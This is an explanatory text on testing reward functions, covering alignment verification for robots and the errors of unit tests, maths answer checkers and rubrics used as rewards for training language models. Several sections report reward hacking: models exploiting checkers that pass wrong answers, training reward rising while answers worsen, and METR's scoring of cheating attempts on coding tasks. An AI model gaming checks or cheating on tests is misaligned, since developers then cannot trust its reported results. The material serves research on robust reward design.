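*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares checking a robot's alignment to a driving test. A person asks the robot a few questions and then passes or fails it. The robot is ε-aligned if, from every state, its policy falls at most ε short of the return that the person's best policy would earn. A valid test keeps the rates of passing misaligned robots and failing aligned ones within limits chosen in advance, and the goal is to find the shortest valid test.

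For exact alignment, ε is zero and no misaligned robot may pass. Brown and colleagues show that such a test exists if the person knows their own reward function, the robot always acts optimally for its own, and both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. Each question checks whether the robot's weights favour an action the person considers best over one they consider worse. If they do for all such pairs in every state, any policy that is best for the robot's reward is also best for the person's. The test can usually leave out most of the questions because they are redundant.

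The four kinds of day in the delivery example give a simplified version. The careful day has to score higher than the other three:

- It beats the slow day if deliveries earn a positive reward.
- It beats the fast day if a breakage costs more than four deliveries earn.
- It beats the reckless day if three breakages cost more than four deliveries earn.

Any reward that satisfies the first two conditions also satisfies the third, so the test needs only two questions. A penalty of 5 passes the test and a penalty of 1 fails. The test doesn't compare the slow and fast days, the pair that lowered the TAC for the penalty of 5, because the best policy doesn't depend on their order.

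In a small gridworld with a goal and dangerous water, Brown and colleagues needed only two questions to test a robot's alignment. One checks whether the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other whether it would rather walk on land than in water. A tester who can see only the robot's actions cannot prove exact alignment, because the robot might act differently the next time it reaches the same state.

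Most people can't write down their reward function, so the researchers also built tests from people's preferences between trajectories. For approximate alignment, they left out pairs whose estimated difference in return was below ε, since a good robot could reasonably disagree about those. In a simulated driving task with a program answering in place of a person, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 preferences collected. In a pilot study with real human preferences, accuracy fell to 72%. The guarantee for exact tests doesn't apply here, because the test depends on the accuracy of the answers and of the reward inferred from them.

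A pass mark is suited to deciding whether to use a reward, while the TAC is more helpful during design, for checking whether the last change was an improvement. Both can use the same ranking. The expert could mark a few pairs that any acceptable reward must rank correctly, such as preferring to stay parked over taking a 10% chance of a crash. The practitioner could then reject any candidate that reverses one of these pairs, whatever its score on the rest.

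## Tests and answer checkers as rewards for language models

Developers now also use tests with a pass mark as rewards for training language models. For coding tasks, a program runs the model's code against unit tests, which compare the code's output with expected results. For maths problems, a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. The model earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. When a task has no single right answer, as in medical advice, another language model can mark the response against a rubric, a written list of criteria worth points.

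Tests and answer checkers are specified rewards, like "minus 1 per breakage", even when a language model writes them, as in Eureka. They need stored answers, test cases or criteria, but no demonstrations. Their errors are unusually easy to measure, because someone can label a few hundred answers as right or wrong and count the checker's mistakes.

### Constant errors

Suppose a checker passes a wrong answer with probability a and fails a right one with probability b. A policy that is right with probability p then earns

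(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a + b is below 1, the expected reward rises with p, so the checker ranks policies correctly and the regret is zero. For example, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, policies that are right 50% and 60% of the time earn expected rewards of 0.45 and 0.52. If a + b is exactly 1, every policy earns the same expected reward, and if it is above 1, the ranking reverses.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for training with GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If w is the share of wrong answers, η the learning speed and σ the standard deviation of the reward, they find that

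rate of change of w = −η × (1 − a − b)/σ × w²(1 − w)²

The sign of 1 − a − b determines whether the model improves, and its size affects only how fast the model changes. An experiment that trained a small model to write Python with artificial errors in the reward confirmed that the direction changes with the sign. The formula also shows that a model learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong (w = 1), however good the checker is.

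### Errors that depend on the answer

Real checkers make more mistakes on some answers than on others. Suppose policy A is right 60% of the time and its wrong answers never pass. Policy B is right 50% of the time, but another 20% of its answers are wrong and pass anyway. If every right answer passes, A earns an average reward of 0.6 and B earns 0.7, so training favours the less accurate policy.

The formula assumes that a, the fraction of wrong answers that pass, is the same for both policies, but it is 0 for A and 0.4 for B. An audit that pooled 100 answers from each policy would miss this difference. In that audit, 20 of the 90 wrong answers would pass, so a would be 0.22, which looks safe.

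False fails can also reverse a ranking, for instance if the checker rejects the format of a quarter of A's right answers. But if the checker accepts at least one right answer to every problem and never passes a wrong one, a policy can earn full reward only by being right every time. With false passes, a policy can earn full reward even if it is often wrong.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two models on sums of decimal numbers, with a perfect checker for comparison. False fails mostly delayed learning. Even when the checker rejected every right answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

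False passes did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, nearly every answer passed by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. A second checker halved the accepted range by passing near misses on only one side of the true answer. It made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results.

Other false passes depended on a feature of the response that was unrelated to the sum. If the feature was common and responses with it were usually better than average, accuracy stalled at too low a level. If responses with the feature were usually worse than average, accuracy collapsed. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten mostly prevented the stalling, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The researchers designed these errors themselves, so the experiments show that such failures are possible but don't measure how common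 they are.

### How often maths checkers are wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three checkers that compare maths answers using hand-written rules. They took 8,000 examples from four training sets and used GPT-4o to label each answer right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

More than 99% of the answers that passed were right, but on average only 86% of right answers passed, so b was about 14%. It was 22% on the hardest set and rose with the ability of the model giving the answers, so a checker that works at the start of a project may get worse as the models improve. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most false fails to differences in language, formatting and notation.

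*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *TinyV* analysis found that over 38% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were right. This is a share of rejections, so it can't be compared directly with b, the share of right answers that are rejected. If a model is right 80% of the time and b is 14%, about 11 of every 100 answers are right but rejected. Even if the checker also rejects all 20 wrong answers, over a third of its rejections are mistakes.

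### Correcting the reward during training

If a and b are known, Cai and colleagues show how to remove their effect on average by replacing each reward R with

(R − a)/(1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which would cancel the correction if it came first. The researchers therefore feed in the corrected values after that step. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate, which makes sense because constant errors don't change which policy is best.

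A second correction needs only b, the share of right answers that the checker rejects. It multiplies the update from each passed answer by b and the update from each failed answer by b − 1. The updates from right answers then cancel on average, so training mainly makes wrong answers less likely. A small language model rechecks a random sample of the rejected answers to estimate b, a step Cai and colleagues call an appeal.

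The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Rules | Language model as judge | Rules and appeals | Rules, appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

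The correction improved on plain rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals alone did worse than plain rules on three of the four models, perhaps because the second checker passed some wrong answers along with the right ones that the rules had rejected.

In another test, b was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and a was 20%. Training without a correction lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though a + b never exceeded 65%. Both corrections raised accuracy above 31%. The corrections can therefore help when error rates aren't constant, but they aren't guaranteed to.

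### Unit tests that pass wrong programs

A wrong program that passes weak tests passes them every time, so the reward error doesn't average out over training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of this error by training the same small coding model twice on 250 programming tasks, once with rewards from the original tests (about three per task) and once with rewards from about 105 newer tests per task. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance and repeated the training with five random seeds.

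After 400 steps, the model trained on the larger suite was only 0.20 percentage points more accurate on new tasks, and the analysis ruled out a difference above 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but false passes didn't become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

This seems to conflict with the collapses that Egashira and colleagues produced. The results probably differ because the false passes in Egashira's experiments all shared one feature, which a model could learn once and use on every problem. In contrast, the 55 wrong programs in the largest group of false passes that Zhang examined were all different. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that adding problems with weak tests, or with tests that fail correct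 code, led to poor policies or even collapse.

Zhang also found a way to predict, with little compute, which tasks would reward wrong programs. Before training, the model writes 16 solutions to each task, and the developer counts those that pass the original tests but fail the newer ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of false passes rewarded in training. A developer could use the count to decide which tests to improve first.

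The newer tests are sometimes wrong too. Zhang confirmed that only 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them were incorrect. Adding tests can only lower a, since a program must pass all of them, but it can raise b. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the average false-pass rate on 300 problems from 8.27% to 2.11%. They also rejected some correct solutions to 134 of the 257 problems that received new tests, so the researchers later removed problems whose tests were too strict.

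### Errors in coding evaluations

Two audits of tests used for evaluation, not training, show how large checker errors can be. One examined problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that experts had already screened for bad tests. In this audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

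They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required code details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name missing from the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. Problems that models often fail are more likely to have bad tests, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole set. But they found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed.

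OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, and The Decoder reports that roughly 30% of those tasks were flawed.

One evaluation shows how much a result can depend on how cheating is scored. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust, and the 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

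If developers used the same tests as rewards, a test that rejects every reasonable solution would give the model nothing to learn from, and rewarding cheating would encourage more of it.

### Rubrics

A rubric usually scores a response by adding up the points for the criteria it meets, so its weights can be wrong in the same way as the delivery robot's. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 1 point for each of seven useful details and 4 points for avoiding a dangerous recommendation. A dangerous answer with every detail scores 7, while a safe answer with two details scores 6. A developer can find this fault by scoring a few imagined answers, as Knox and colleagues did with imagined car trips.

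In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed points for each criterion with a statistical model from exam marking. The model estimates how hard each criterion is to meet and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. Average scores across four sets of tasks were 1.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO training.

On 200 training examples, *RUBAS* (2026) compared rubrics written by language models with versions revised by people. The revised versions were generally stricter, so a rubric written by a model may pass answers that should fail.

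*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) deliberately damaged medical rubrics and trained a model on each version. On one of four medical benchmarks, the model scored 43.7 after training on ambiguous criteria and 4.3 after training on negated ones. On two of the others, the scores differed by less than a point. A developer who checked only those two could have missed that the rubric rewarded the opposite of what it should.

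In *Autorubric* (2026), training on criteria written by experts raised the average rubric score on 81 held-out prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers also used those prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, so the gain may be partly luck. The score measures only how well responses satisfy this kind of rubric, so raising it is useful only if the rubric describes good responses.

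### Choosing a checker

The simplest way to compare checkers is to run them on answers that people have labelled. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) scores sets of unit tests by the share of correct programs they pass (1 − b) and the share of incorrect programs they reject (1 − a). *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with 13 language models on 168 held-out cases, then trained models with each kind of checker. Using a strong language model as the checker mattered most when the answers were hard to check.

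Huang and colleagues also trained models with different checkers. Training with rules alone led to an average accuracy of 55.0% on six maths benchmarks. When a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules rejected, average accuracy rose to 57.3% and training took about a quarter longer. These figures come from the best point in each run, so luck could account for some of the difference.

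They then fine-tuned the second checker to make it more accurate on labelled answers. The result after training fell to 55.6%, and late in the run the reward rose while GPT-4o judged the answers to be getting worse. The researchers tested which checkers were vulnerable by giving them several kinds of deliberately bad answers. The table shows the highest pass rate across six of these kinds. Precision is the share of passed answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that pass. Both cover only answers the rules had not already passed.

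| Second checker | Precision | Recall | Highest pass rate for bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 25.5% |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 28.5% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.1% |

xVerify-3B resisted bad answers far better than general-verifier, which would be the best choice on precision and recall alone. xVerify-3B gives a verdict directly, while the other three write out their reasoning first. In a training run with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement. Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where they rarely reject correct answers, and elsewhere adding a second checker that gives its verdict directly.

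A trial training run is no substitute for testing the checker on bad answers. The small language model in the first row caused no visible problems when used as the checker in training, even though it accepted up to a quarter of the bad answers. The researchers suspect that the model they were training wasn't capable enough to find this weakness. If so, the same checker could fail when used to train a stronger model.
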